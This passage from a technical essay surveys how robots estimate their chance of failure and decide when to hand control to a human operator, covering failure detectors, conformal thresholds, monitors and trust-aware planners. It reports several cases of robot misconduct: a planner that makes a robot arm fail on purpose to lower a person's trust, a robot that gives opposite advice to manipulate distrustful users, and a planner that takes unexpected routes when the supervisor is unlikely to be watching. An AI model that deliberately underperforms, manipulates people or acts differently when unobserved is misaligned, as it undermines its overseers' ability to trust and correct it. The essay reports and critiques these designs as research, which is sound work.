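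Both results come from simulated tasks much like those the models were trained on. Zollo and Zemel say the results are no evidence that the policies are safe on real robots.

### Learning from finished attempts

A more direct approach is to let the robot try many tasks, record which attempts succeed, and train a second network to predict the outcome. SAFE, a failure detector that Gu and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. Its input is the vision-language-action model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes a movement. Gu and colleagues trained one detector across several tasks, hoping that failures would produce similar hidden states even when the tasks differed.

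SAFE's training marks every step of an attempt with the final result. That is a crude lesson. If the arm approaches a cup perfectly and then drops it, the perfect approach also counts as an example of failure. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues replaced this with temporal-difference learning, a technique from reinforcement learning in which each estimate learns from the one after it:

1. The robot attempts tasks with its usual policy, and the engineers record whether each attempt succeeds.
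2. The second network estimates the chance of success at every step, from what has happened so far.
3. At the last step, training pulls the estimate towards the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. At each earlier step, training pulls the estimate towards the network's own estimate one step later.

In symbols, training minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(f(h_t)-f(h_{t+1})\big)^2+\big(f(h_T)-y\big)^2,$$

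where $h_t$ is the record of the attempt up to step $t$, $f$ is the estimate and $y$ is the result. In practice a periodically updated copy of the network supplies the later estimate, which keeps training stable. Suppose the estimate is 0.8 during the approach and 0.4 after the grip slips. Training moves the first figure towards 0.4 instead of all the way towards 0. Attempts in which a similar approach led to a firm grip pull it back up.

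Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also prove that the estimate with the best possible Brier score at each step is the policy's value function. This is $V$ from the truck example, but here the only reward is 1 for success, so $V$ is the probability of success given everything so far.

The evaluation used LIBERO and recordings from two real arms. The WidowX recordings cover 532 attempts at eight pick-and-place tasks. The Franka recordings cover 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures each. A detector that always reported 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25. On Franka tasks left out of its training, a version of SAFE that keeps track of earlier steps scored 0.288, worse than the constant 50%. The same network with temporal-difference training scored 0.215. On unfamiliar WidowX tasks, temporal-difference training improved the score from 0.213 to 0.153.

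Better calibration can come with worse separation of successes from failures. With OpenVLA on unfamiliar LIBERO-10 tasks, temporal-difference training improved SAFE's Brier score from 0.255 to 0.218, but its ROC-AUC fell from 69% to 65%. That trade may suit a designer who needs an accurate estimate to compare with a break-even risk, such as the 20% in the grid-world example, but it may not suit someone who only wants to pick out the riskiest attempts for review.

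The action probabilities had ranked attempts no better than chance, but Francis-Meretzki and colleagues got better results by feeding the sequence of probabilities into a network trained with temporal-difference learning. The network reached an ROC-AUC of 73% on unfamiliar LIBERO-10 tasks, and its Brier score of 0.197 was better than that of either hidden-state version. The probabilities therefore contain information about success, but extracting it requires labelled attempts. Because the method uses only action probabilities, it is also useful for commercial models whose hidden states are inaccessible.

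A robot with a low estimate may be able to choose a better movement instead of handing off control immediately. In a further experiment, the software sampled ten possible movements at each step, simulated one step ahead and chose the movement with the highest estimated chance of success. On three unfamiliar tasks, this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 13%, to 55%. The method needs a simulator while the robot is working, which isn't available in a real kitchen.

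### Detecting when the robot needs help

A forecast of failure does not settle when during the attempt the robot should call somebody. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small network to answer that question step by step. They used a model called π0-FAST on an xArm7 robot arm in a toy kitchen, with tasks such as lifting a carrot and putting a pot in the sink. For every token, the software computes four numbers:

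- the entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many values;
- the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability;
- an estimate of the ambiguity in the situation itself;
- an estimate of how much the network lacks relevant knowledge.

The small network reads these numbers in sequence and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at the current step. Karli and colleagues trained it in two ways. In one version, an expert marked each step where the robot's movement did not contribute to progress. In the other, the only label was whether the whole attempt had succeeded, so the network had to infer which steps led to failure.

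On 160 attempts in familiar scenes, the version with step-by-step labels caught 78% of the steps the expert had marked, and 80% of its alarms were correct. The version with only outcome labels caught 19%, and 85% of its alarms were correct. It rarely interrupted attempts that were going well, but it tended to call for help later in failing ones. Step-by-step labels clearly help, but they require an expert to judge every step, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are partly subjective. The labels also record only whether the robot had stopped making progress, while the fourth premise concerns whether a person would have done better.

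### Conformal prediction

Each of these methods produces a number, but someone must still decide how low confidence may fall before the robot asks for help. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold from cases that the developers kept out of training.

*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren and colleagues, 2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. Its system, KnowNo, presents a language model with several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question. It then discards options whose probability falls below a threshold, which is set so that the correct option is kept at a rate chosen beforehand. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person. Yuan and colleagues observe that this assumes the robot can physically do whatever the language model picks.

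Yuan and colleagues removed that assumption. In their system, the robot's policy generates ten movement sequences, and a separate network, called a world model, predicts what the cameras would record after each one. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole", and assigns a probability to each distinct description. The list of descriptions also includes "none of the above".

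The threshold comes from 80 cases in which the researchers marked the correct options:

1. For each case, they take the lowest probability that the vision-language model gave to any correct option at any stage of the task, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model nearly overlooked a correct option.
2. They sort the 80 scores and, for a target of 85%, pick the 69th smallest, because $81\times0.85=68.85$, which rounds up to 69.
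3. If that score is, say, 0.7, the robot will from then on keep every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

If a new case comes from the same source as the 80 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 81 places when they are ranked together. The chance that it is no higher than the 69th-lowest old score is therefore at least $69/81\approx85.2\%$, and whenever that happens, all the correct options stay on the list. This holds even for a poor vision-language model, but such a model gets higher scores, which lower the cut-off and lengthen the lists, so the robot asks more often.

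The robot's request depends on which options remain on the list. If several remain, it asks a question, such as which of the two holes the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement. This distinction matters for handoffs because an ambiguous instruction calls for an answer and gives no reason to think the person would control the arm better.

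Yuan and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a Franka arm that placed a cup in one of two bins or inserted a table leg into one of two holes. The system reached the 85% target while asking fewer unnecessary questions than versions that used the vision-language model's unstructured probabilities. On the cup task, an earlier system without calibration had improved the robot's success rate by 45% for clear instructions but only 15% for ambiguous ones, because it picked an option confidently when it should have asked. Adding calibration and questions improved the rate by another 15% in the ambiguous cases. But each test set had only 40 cases, so a measured rate of 85% could reflect a true rate of about 75% to 95%.

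### What the guarantee covers

The 85% is an average over situations like those in the calibration data. It is not the probability that the robot is right in the present situation. Suppose that four fifths of the cases are easy and one fifth are hard, and that the correct option survives in 95% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones. The average is

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.45=0.85,$$

so the guarantee holds, although in a hard case the robot is more likely than not to have discarded a correct option. Nothing on the list tells the operator that this is a hard case.

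The guarantee also applies only to the list, not the physical result. Yuan and colleagues assume that the written descriptions accurately describe what each movement will do. If the world model predicts that the table leg will slide into the hole but the leg jams, the attempt fails even if the list is correct.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) applies the guarantee to the success of the whole task, which is more relevant to deciding when to hand off control. The robot looks up recorded demonstrations that resemble its current view and uses them as examples. A small added network predicts how far the robot's next movement will depart from what an expert would do. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the robot asks the expert, who supplies the movement.

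To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues run complete attempts with each candidate value and count the failures. Each value needs its own attempts because the threshold affects which situations the robot faces later. They then use a statistical test to decide which values are safe enough. Suppose the limit is 20% failures and one threshold gives 10 failures in 100 attempts. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would have 10 or fewer failures only about 0.6% of the time, so the evidence for this threshold is strong. With 15 failures, the probability rises to about 13%, and the evidence is too weak. The test becomes stricter as the number of candidates grows, because with enough candidates one will look safe by luck. The robot uses the passing value that produces the fewest requests.

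The method met its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and LIBERO task group. In the other, it reached 78.9% against a target of 80%, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance. The timing of help also affected success. With π0-FAST, average success was 62.8% without help, 65.5% with help at random moments, and 72.0% with the same amount of help at moments the method chose. A version that used the spread of the model's action probabilities instead of the learned predictor asked for help more often and succeeded less often.

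These are good results for the method, but some of the targets it met were modest, at only 35% or 40% for the longest tasks. With π0-FAST, the robot asked for help at 66% of its decision points on these tasks and still failed more than half the time. Across all 12 combinations, the rate of requests ranged from 14% to 66%. A later section considers how a person would cope with that many. The "expert" here was another trained policy, not a person, and it could supply a single movement immediately without first having to work out what was happening.

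The guarantee also stops holding when the robot changes. Liu and colleagues let the robot add the expert's corrections to its stored demonstrations. This improved its performance but changed its behaviour, so they had to recalibrate with new attempts after every update. A fleet operator would have to do the same after installing new software.

### Unfamiliar tasks and scenes

The argument's second premise requires estimates that are accurate in the robot's actual situation, and distribution shift is the hardest test of that. The table compares results in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For SAFE, the unfamiliar condition is a new task with the same robot and setting. For INSIGHT, it is 469 attempts at the same tasks, with objects in new places and some objects the robot had never seen.

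| Estimate | Source | Measure | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, WidowX arm | Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | ROC-AUC | 76% | 70% |
| SAFE, Franka arm | Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | ROC-AUC | 71% | 57% |
| SAFE with temporal-difference training, Franka arm | Francis-Meretzki and colleagues | ROC-AUC | 80% | 68% |
| INSIGHT, step-by-step labels | Karli and colleagues | Steps needing help that it caught | 78% | 43% |
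| Conformal threshold on entropy | Karli and colleagues | Steps needing help that it caught | 82% | 75% |

Every estimate got worse when the objects were moved, though by very different amounts. The conformal threshold seems to have held up best, but it did so by triggering constant requests for help. In familiar scenes, about two thirds of its alarms were false. Karli and colleagues had set it to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help, and it missed 18% in familiar scenes but 25% in the changed ones. A conformal guarantee requires new cases to come from the same source as the calibration cases, and moving the objects broke that condition.

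INSIGHT looks better if one alarm anywhere in a failing attempt counts as detecting the failure. By that standard, the version with step-by-step labels caught 96% of failures in familiar scenes and 91% in changed ones. Judging from the reported averages, however, it also raised an alarm in about half of the successful attempts in changed scenes, so an operator could not learn much from a single alarm there.

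Predictions got worse under larger shifts. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a predictor trained on OpenVLA's simulated LIBERO-10 attempts, unchanged, to the real WidowX arm. Its ROC-AUC was 54%, close to chance, and its Brier score was 0.413, far worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. They conclude that their predictor generalizes to new tasks within one environment but not to new environments or robots.

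Karli and colleagues, who are more hopeful, tested transfer in the other direction, from the real kitchen to LIBERO, where a second, differently trained copy of π0-FAST controlled the robot. The detector trained on the original 160 attempts caught 39% of the failed attempts there. Adding the 469 attempts from changed scenes to its training raised this to 72%, while a detector trained on LIBERO itself caught 91%. They describe this as effective transfer. The improvement suggests that more varied experience helps, but the detector still missed more than a quarter of the failures.

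So the second premise is reasonable for a learned robot when its tasks and surroundings are close to those its developers calibrated it for, but it weakens quickly beyond them. This would matter less if the robot could recognize when a task or place was unfamiliar, which some monitors try to do.

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) records the policy's hidden states during successful attempts and computes their average and spread. During a task, it measures how far the current hidden state is from that average, adjusting for how much each feature varies. If the distance exceeds a threshold, such as one that nearly all successful attempts stay below, the robot can pause. SentryVLA also uses a conformal method to calculate an upper bound on how far a proposed movement departs from an expert's. Lyu and colleagues claim that this guarantee holds only for situations like those in the calibration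 data and treat performance elsewhere as an empirical question.

This kind of distance measures how unfamiliar a situation is, not how dangerous it is. A general-purpose robot will often encounter new objects that it can handle well, and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues object that monitors for unfamiliarity can be too restrictive for such robots. A warning from this monitor, like a failed assumption check, is best treated as a reason to doubt the confidence score.

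### Failures that raise no alarm

A robot can also fail in a state that every monitor scores as normal. Conformal methods do not rule this out, and the way designers set the alarm threshold can hide the problem. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, following SAFE, compute their threshold from successful attempts alone, which guarantees that a new successful attempt will pass without an alarm at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

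Yuan and colleagues' system is dangerous when its list contains only one option and that option is wrong. The 85% target allows the correct option to be missing from the list in up to 15% of cases. If a single incorrect movement remains, the robot carries it out without asking. Asking whenever several options remain therefore protects against errors only when the model's output shows uncertainty.

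More calibration data of the same kind would make the threshold more precise but would not reveal errors absent from the data. A robot that is confidently wrong does not request help, so a handoff can happen only if the operator notices the problem.

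## Operator trust as the signal for control

An operator's trust in a robot partly determines whether they notice its mistakes. Muir and Moray found that operators watched automation less the more they trusted it. An operator with a joystick can override any estimate the robot computes, or fail to step in when the estimate is wrong. The argument for trust-gated control is that software that tracks trust could let the robot respond before either happens.

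*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) quantifies the effect of these reactions. A supervisor either watches the robot or does other work. The robot can take the route the supervisor expects, or a more efficient one that looks wrong because the supervisor's map differs from the robot's. The planner chose the expected route while trust was low and the more efficient one once the supervisor was less likely to be watching. The study's 79 participants could earn extra points by labelling images instead of monitoring the robot. The robot using this planner had a much lower total cost, counting the supervisor's time, than one that always took the expected route. By the last round, trust in it averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.39 for a robot that always took the more efficient route.

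The builders' case is strongest here, because trust affects how much work the person and the robot get done together. As Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge, it assumes that the robot's model of the task is correct. If the model may be wrong, they suggest penalizing unobserved failures so that the planner doesn't build complete trust that the robot hasn't earned.

### Inferring trust from what the operator does

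Operators can't rate their trust every few seconds and still do their job. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's 2015 model, OPTIMo, therefore treats trust as a hidden variable, which software estimates from its causes and effects. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), describes the model and tests it on a simulated drone that follows the edge of a road, forest or coastline. The operator takes over by pushing a stick on a gamepad and gives control back by releasing it. The operator also presses buttons to report whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rates it on a scale after each session of about a minute.

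OPTIMo divides the flight into short windows, typically of three seconds, and keeps a probability for every level of trust $t$ between 0 and 1. In each window it takes three steps:

1. It predicts the new level of trust from the old one and the drone's performance $p_k$, which is 1 if the tracking software found an edge to follow throughout the window and 0 if it found none. The prediction centres on
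$$\mu_k=t_{k-1}+\omega_b+\omega_p\,p_k+\omega_d\,(p_k-p_{k-1}).$$
2. It checks each possible level against whether the supervisor intervened. Low trust, a recent drop in trust or a change of task makes intervention more likely.
3. If the supervisor pressed a button or gave a rating, it checks the levels against that too. Levels that fit the evidence badly lose probability.

The weights $\omega$ differ from person to person, and the software learns them from each supervisor's early sessions. For one participant, trust rose by 0.0064 in each window of steady good tracking, fell by 0.0118 when tracking first failed, and fell by another 0.0089 in every further window of failure. With steady trust and no change of task, the same person's chance of intervening was

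$$\sigma(131.2-157.1\,t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Platt scaling. At a trust of 0.8 this gives 99.6%, and at 0.9 it gives less than 0.01%. A trust of 0.8 therefore did not mean 80% confidence that the drone would succeed. For this supervisor, it meant taking the stick.

Xu trained OPTIMo on five sessions from each of 21 people and tested it on their next five. Its typical error in predicting their trust ratings was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.12 when it used one long window per session. The best competing model, which used one set of weights for everybody and an outside measure of performance, had an error of 0.14. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the ratings for only a third of the participants, although with only five ratings per person, a real correlation would be easy to miss.

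### Slowing down when trust falls

Xu then connected the trust estimate to the drone's behaviour. The software compares the current estimate with its peak over the last 15 seconds. If the drop exceeds a threshold based on the supervisor's earlier interventions, the drone slows down and steers more smoothly until trust recovers. The slower flight is meant to look hesitant, so that the supervisor takes control sooner, and to leave more time for a correction. The drone doesn't hand over control itself.

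In the main experiment, 46 people each supervised three versions of the drone. One slowed to 80% of its speed when trust fell, one slowed to 60%, and one ignored trust. All three learned from the supervisor's corrections. The 80% version ranked best on average, both on coverage and workload combined and on the supervisors' judgments of its collaboration and trustworthiness. The evidence was strong for the judgments (p ≤ 0.01) but weak for coverage and workload (p ≤ 0.10), and no single measure showed a significant difference in size. People trusted the 60% version least, and many found its slowness frustrating.

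These results support mild caution after a loss of trust, but they don't establish that trust was the right trigger. None of the drones slowed down at random moments or when its own tracking became unreliable. Without a random-timing comparison like Liu and colleagues', it is hard to separate the benefit of slowing down from the benefit of doing so when trust falls.

### Planning ahead for the operator's reaction

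In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that takes a person's trust into account when planning, before anything has gone wrong. Their trust-POMDP extends the kind of model the doughnut truck's planner used. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden and the planner works with probabilities over it. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

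A robot arm and a person clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object instead. The team gains 1 point if the arm moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses no points if the arm drops a bottle, 4 if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. The team scores 0 when the person picks up an object.

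Chen and colleagues assume that a person who gives the arm a chance $b$ of success lets it continue with probability

$$\sigma\big(b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F\big),$$

where $r_S$ and $r_F$ are the points for success and failure, and $b$ rises with trust. For the glass, the expression in brackets is $3b-9(1-b)=12b-9$. The person is then as likely to intervene as not when $b$ is 0.75. For a bottle it is just $b$, which is never negative, so even a distrustful person lets the arm try at least half the time. Data from 222 online participants supplied the details. Trust rose when the arm succeeded and fell when it failed, more steeply from a high level. When the person intervened, trust stayed level or slipped a little. A version of the behaviour model that left trust out fitted the data only slightly worse.

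The resulting plan starts with the bottles, which people will let the arm attempt, and leaves the glass until trust has risen. Chen and colleagues compared it with a planner that ignored trust and had the arm reach for the glass first. With 201 people watching videos online, the trust-aware plan reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. With 20 people beside a real arm, nobody intervened on the can and interventions on the glass fell by 71%. The trust-aware plan also scored significantly higher in both experiments. The arm always succeeded, so every intervention was a false handoff. A fixed rule of taking the safest objects first might also have prevented many of them, but neither experiment tested one.

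When the arm is unreliable, the problem is too much trust. Chen and colleagues gave the arm a 90% chance of dropping the glass, which makes an attempt worth $0.1\times3-0.9\times9=-7.8$ points on average, against 0 if the person takes over. They also cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3 and let the planner make the arm fail on purpose. In simulation, the arm reached for the can first to test the person's trust. If the simulated person let it continue, the planner inferred that trust was high, and the arm deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would probably step in when it reached for the glass. If the person intervened on the can, trust was already low and the arm had no need to fail on purpose.

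Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximized trust. Chen and colleagues conclude that always maximizing trust can harm performance when robots fail. That seems right, and it counts against any scheme that treats more trust as better. The exact figures deserve less weight because they come from a model of people, and no real participant faced the deliberate failures. The model also doesn't account for the possibility that someone who discovered the failures were deliberate might never trust the arm again.

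Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, found a related problem in simulation. Their robot scans buildings for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. In a model where distrustful people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, the robot can score well by recommending the opposite of the action it is meant to bring about. Guo and colleagues call this manipulation, and to discourage it they add a reward for gaining trust that is largest at the start of the mission.

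The planner used deliberate failures to lower the person's trust, and it could calculate that this was worthwhile only because it already had the figure of 90% for the glass. That figure is a self-assessment, although here the researchers supplied it. Trust helped predict what the person would do about the risk, but gave no information about the risk itself. An arm that could speak might have warned the person instead, but this one could not speak.

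### Matching autonomy to trust

A more direct scheme gives the robot as much authority as the operator's trust would support. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) considers this idea for an earthquake rescue in which one person and two robots search damaged buildings. Only the person can treat the injured, and only the robots can detect a gas leak that may explode. The software first learns from practice trials how each person's trust relates to the pattern of questions and orders. It then infers trust from the messages between the person and the robots.

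Li and Zhang define the level of autonomy as $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the probability that a robot obeys an order that conflicts with its own priorities. The intuitive rule is to make autonomy proportional to the operator's trust in the robot, since people tend to accept more autonomy from robots they trust. This rule avoids surprising the operator and needs no model of the operator's skill.

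The rule works poorly in the gas leak example. If trust is 0.3 and the rule sets autonomy to the same value, a robot on its way to shut off the gas would obey 70% of the orders to go elsewhere, even though the operator giving them cannot detect the leak. Li and Zhang argue that such passive matching wastes the robot's abilities and invites micromanagement. They use matching only when trust is stable. At the start of a mission, or after something has damaged trust, their robots instead try to build it up, for example by explaining a decision, asking for confirmation or reporting the estimated probability of danger.

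Sixteen students tried the system in a simulated rescue. With the trust-building robots, nearly every mission ended without an explosion, a significant improvement on the baseline, and participants sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred it, though two wanted a manual override. The baseline robots, however, stayed at the level of autonomy that matched each person's trust after the practice trials, so the experiment doesn't compare trust-building with adjusting autonomy as trust changes. Some of the benefit may also have come from telling people about the danger, regardless of how that affected their trust. Li and Zhang list displaying the machine's confidence as a repair method, so self-assessment helps even when operator trust is the signal for control.

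### Trust as a forecast of success

The argument's third premise is that the operator's trust estimates the robot's chance of success less well than the robot does. The two signals differ in more than accuracy:

| | Robot's self-assessment | Operator's trust |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The robot's chance of meeting a standard on this task | The operator's willingness to depend on the robot |
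| Where it comes from | The robot's model, sensors and recorded attempts | Past experience, the operator's view of the scene, and temperament |
| What usually changes it | New sensor readings or a new prediction | A success, failure or surprise that the operator notices |
| How to check it | Against the robot's successes and failures | Against ratings or the operator's behaviour |
| What it tends to miss | Whatever the model or training data leave out | A change in difficulty that the operator hasn't noticed |

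A trust signal built up over past interactions can be right on average but wrong about the next task. Guo and colleagues represent trust with two running totals, $\alpha$ for good experiences and $\beta$ for bad ones, and its average level is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that succeeds on 66% of its searches in clear weather and none in rain. If half its searches take place in rain and every result counts equally, the average trust level settles near 0.33. This matches the drone's overall success rate but is far too low for clear weather and too high for rain.

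A robot's past success is even weaker evidence that it can do a hard task when the robot helps choose its tasks, because it may have chosen easy ones. Xie and colleagues asked people which of four types of drone they had worked with. Among those who had worked with a cautious drone of low ability, 52.5% identified it correctly and 22.5% mistook it for a cautious drone of high ability. The researchers attribute the mistake to the cautious drone choosing easier locations and so succeeding more often.

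Low trust can also keep operators from seeing the evidence that would correct it. In the table-clearing data, trust didn't rise when people intervened, because they never saw whether the arm would have succeeded. If a rule lowers the robot's autonomy whenever trust is low, the robot gets fewer chances to show it can do the task, and trust may stay low even if the robot is competent. One way to avoid this is to start with harmless tasks, as the trust-POMDP does.

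An operator can trust a drone in general and still take over because it is raining. Muir and Moray's operators did not extend their distrust of one component to independent ones, and participants in the drone study also separated abilities. Their ratings of the drone's ability changed by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 between searching and mapping, which both depend on taking photographs in bad weather, and by 0.17 between searching and fighting fires. The difference is modest, but it suggests that operators judge a robot in more detail than one trust score can represent. The table-clearing model allows for this by letting the same level of trust produce a different expectation for each object. OPTIMo and the matching rule reduce these judgments to a single number and lose most of the detail about the present situation.

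Trust also varies for reasons unrelated to the robot. In Xu's data from 21 people, trust ratings depended strongly on who the person was and how often they had intervened, but only weakly on the robot's record of its failures (p = 0.08). Under a rule that matches autonomy to trust, two supervisors could give the same robot different levels of autonomy on the same terrain. A difference in piloting skill might justify this, but trust ratings don't measure that skill.

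The weak link between trust and recorded failures does not prove the third premise, because the robot's record was a crude form of self-assessment. It registered a failure only when the software found no edge to follow. A drone that followed the wrong tree line therefore had a clean record, even though supervisors would have been right to lose trust in it.

None of these studies compares operator trust with robot self-assessment as a predictor of the robot's success on the same trials. Xu recorded trust, the robot's failure signal and its tracking performance, but used them to predict trust and interventions. Xie and colleagues analysed what made people delegate. For a direct comparison, researchers would ask the operator and the robot for a forecast before each task and then leave the robot in control, because an intervention hides whether the robot would have succeeded. They would use simulation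 if failure were dangerous. Scoring both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes would show which predicts success better.

Until someone tests it, the premise that a robot's self-assessment is a better signal for control than operator trust is plausible for robots working in conditions their developers calibrated them for. In those conditions, the robot's estimate can respond to the particular task, while an operator's general level of trust mostly can't. There is little reason to assume the premise holds in other conditions, where a learned predictor's accuracy can fall close to chance and an attentive operator could easily do better.

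### What the robot's estimate leaves out

An operator may distrust a capable robot because it pursues the wrong goal. Xie and colleagues separated this concern from doubts about ability. Their 400 participants chose between letting a drone pick its own location and giving up points to steer it. Half believed another person was flying the drone, and the main analysis uses the 200 who knew it was a robot. Participants saw the results of five searches, then made the same choice for mapping and firefighting without seeing any results. Throughout, they rated the drone's ability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it.

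The drone's ability, its appetite for risk and the part of trust that these two didn't explain each helped to predict whether people delegated to it. The effect of risk appetite depended on whether the drone's attitude matched the participant's. People who preferred the riskier option were more willing to delegate to a drone they thought was a risk-taker, and people who preferred the safer option were less willing. The researchers compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit, penalizes extra variables and is lower for better models. A model with overall trust alone scored 82 points worse than the full model. Dropping only the drone's appetite for risk from the full model made the score 84 points worse.

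Overall trust was not enough to tell who would delegate. This is a problem for trust-gated control, which uses a trust score to represent the operator's attitude. This doesn't mean self-assessment should replace trust, because self-assessment also lacks most of the missing information about aims. For example, the Colorado framework's indicator for alignment with the user's intent is unfinished. A drone could be 95% confident of photographing the most targets when the operator cares more about getting the drone back.

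The operator may also have information about the scene that the robot lacks, as with the drone on the wrong tree line. A sudden loss of trust can be the first sign of such an error. But the robot can't tell from the trust score whether the operator has spotted a hazard or is merely nervous. It would learn more by asking why the operator is worried than by lowering its level of autonomy and carrying on.

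The clearest advantage of using trust is that it helps predict whether the operator will intervene even when the robot could finish by itself. Suppose a robot has a 95% chance of finishing a route if left alone, but its path looks so strange that the supervisor will stop it six times in ten. It will finish only $0.4\times0.95=38\%$ of its runs. A simulation that leaves out the supervisor would give 95%, which is a correct estimate of the robot's competence but far too high as a forecast of mission success. A slower route that the supervisor accepts may be better.

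Software's ability to forecast intervention is less certain. In the 46-person experiment, OPTIMo's predictions of whether the supervisor would intervene were right in 73% of the windows after training. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people intervened. If they left the drone alone in 73% of the windows, a program that always predicted no intervention would have been just as accurate.

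## The rule for handing over

The argument's first premise is that control should go to whichever party is more likely to succeed, after allowing for losses. To state this as a rule, let $p$ be the robot's chance of success if it keeps control, and $q$ the person's chance of success after a handoff. Let $L$ be the loss from a failure, and $c$ the loss from the handoff itself, such as the operator's time and any delay.

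If the robot keeps control, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. If it hands over, the expected loss is $(1-q)L+c$. Handing over is therefore better when

$$(1-p)L>(1-q)L+c,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<q-\frac{c}{L}.$$

In the grid-world example, $q=1$ and $c/L=1/5$, so the threshold is 0.8, which matches the 20% break-even risk.

As long as a handoff has some downside, the threshold lies below $q$, so a robot that is only slightly worse than the person should keep control. The threshold moves closer to $q$ as failure becomes more serious. A drone carrying urgently needed medicine may have to hand over when an equally confident empty drone should fly on. The rule also assumes that a failure is equally bad whoever is in control. Otherwise, each side of the first inequality needs its own $L$.

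A self-assessment supplies only $p$, whether it is based on simulated runs, as in the work of Israelsen and colleagues, or on a predictor trained on earlier attempts. Someone has to supply $q$, $c$ and $L$ separately. A designer who programs a robot to call for help whenever its confidence drops below 90% is making assumptions about all three, even if they are unstated.

### Easy and hard situations

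Suppose that the person succeeds 95% of the time after a handoff and that each handoff costs 5% of the loss from a failure. Then $q=0.95$, $c=0.05L$ and the threshold is 0.90. Four fifths of the robot's situations are easy, and it succeeds in 98% of them. The rest are hard, and it succeeds in 58% of those. Its overall success rate is

$$0.8\times0.98+0.2\times0.58=0.90,$$

which is exactly at the threshold. The table gives the expected loss for five ways of deciding who drives.

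| Who drives | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The robot, always | $0.100L$ |
| The person, always | $0.100L$ |
| The person in every hard situation, the robot otherwise | $0.036L$ |
| The person in half the hard situations, the robot otherwise | $0.068L$ |
| The person in half the hard situations and a quarter of the easy ones, the robot otherwise | $0.084L$ |

An operator whose trust equals the robot's average success rate of 90% is right about the robot overall but has no reason to prefer either driver. With slightly more trust, the operator would always leave the robot in control, and with slightly less, the operator would always take over. The expected loss would be $0.10L$ either way. A perfect estimate for each situation, shown in the third row, cuts the loss by nearly two thirds. The last two rows show imperfect estimates. Missing half the hard situations removes half of the improvement,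 and the false handoffs in the last row halve the remaining improvement.

A missed handoff in this example costs $0.42L-0.10L=0.32L$, four times as much as a false one, which costs $0.10L-0.02L=0.08L$. But easy situations are four times as common. If $d$ is the share of hard situations in which the robot hands over and $f$ is the share of easy ones, the expected loss works out at

$$0.10L-0.064\,(d-f)\,L .$$

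Handing over at random makes $d$ and $f$ equal, so it gains nothing no matter how often the robot does it. A signal helps only to the extent that it triggers a handover more often in hard situations than in easy ones.

The formula doesn't depend on where the signal comes from. An attentive operator who takes over in 70% of the hard situations and 10% of the easy ones would reduce the loss to about $0.062L$, which is lower than the loss with a robot that misses half the hard situations and makes no false handoffs. The first premise therefore supports using whichever signal better separates hard situations from easy ones, whether that is self-assessment or trust. The second and third premises address which signal does this better.

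The example also assumed that the person does equally well in all situations, which may be wrong. Thick fog, for example, can keep both a camera and a driver from seeing. Suppose the person succeeds in only 60% of the hard situations. The threshold in those situations falls to 0.55, so the robot, which succeeds in 58% of them, should keep control even though it fails in the other 42%. A robot that estimated its own chances perfectly but still assumed $q=0.95$ would hand over every hard situation, for an expected loss of $0.106L$, slightly worse than if it never handed over.

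### From one handoff to a whole journey

The threshold rule treats a handoff as one choice between two drivers. A vehicle stuck behind a parked truck has more options. It can wait, edge out for a better view, ask permission to overtake or take another road, and each choice affects later decisions. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues introduced a planner for such problems in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020). Their *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022) develops it in full, with the parked truck as the main example.

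The vehicle has four levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the person drives. Under verified autonomy, the vehicle asks for approval before each manoeuvre. Under supervised autonomy, it drives while the person watches, ready to take over. Under unsupervised autonomy, it drives without needing anyone to watch or take over.

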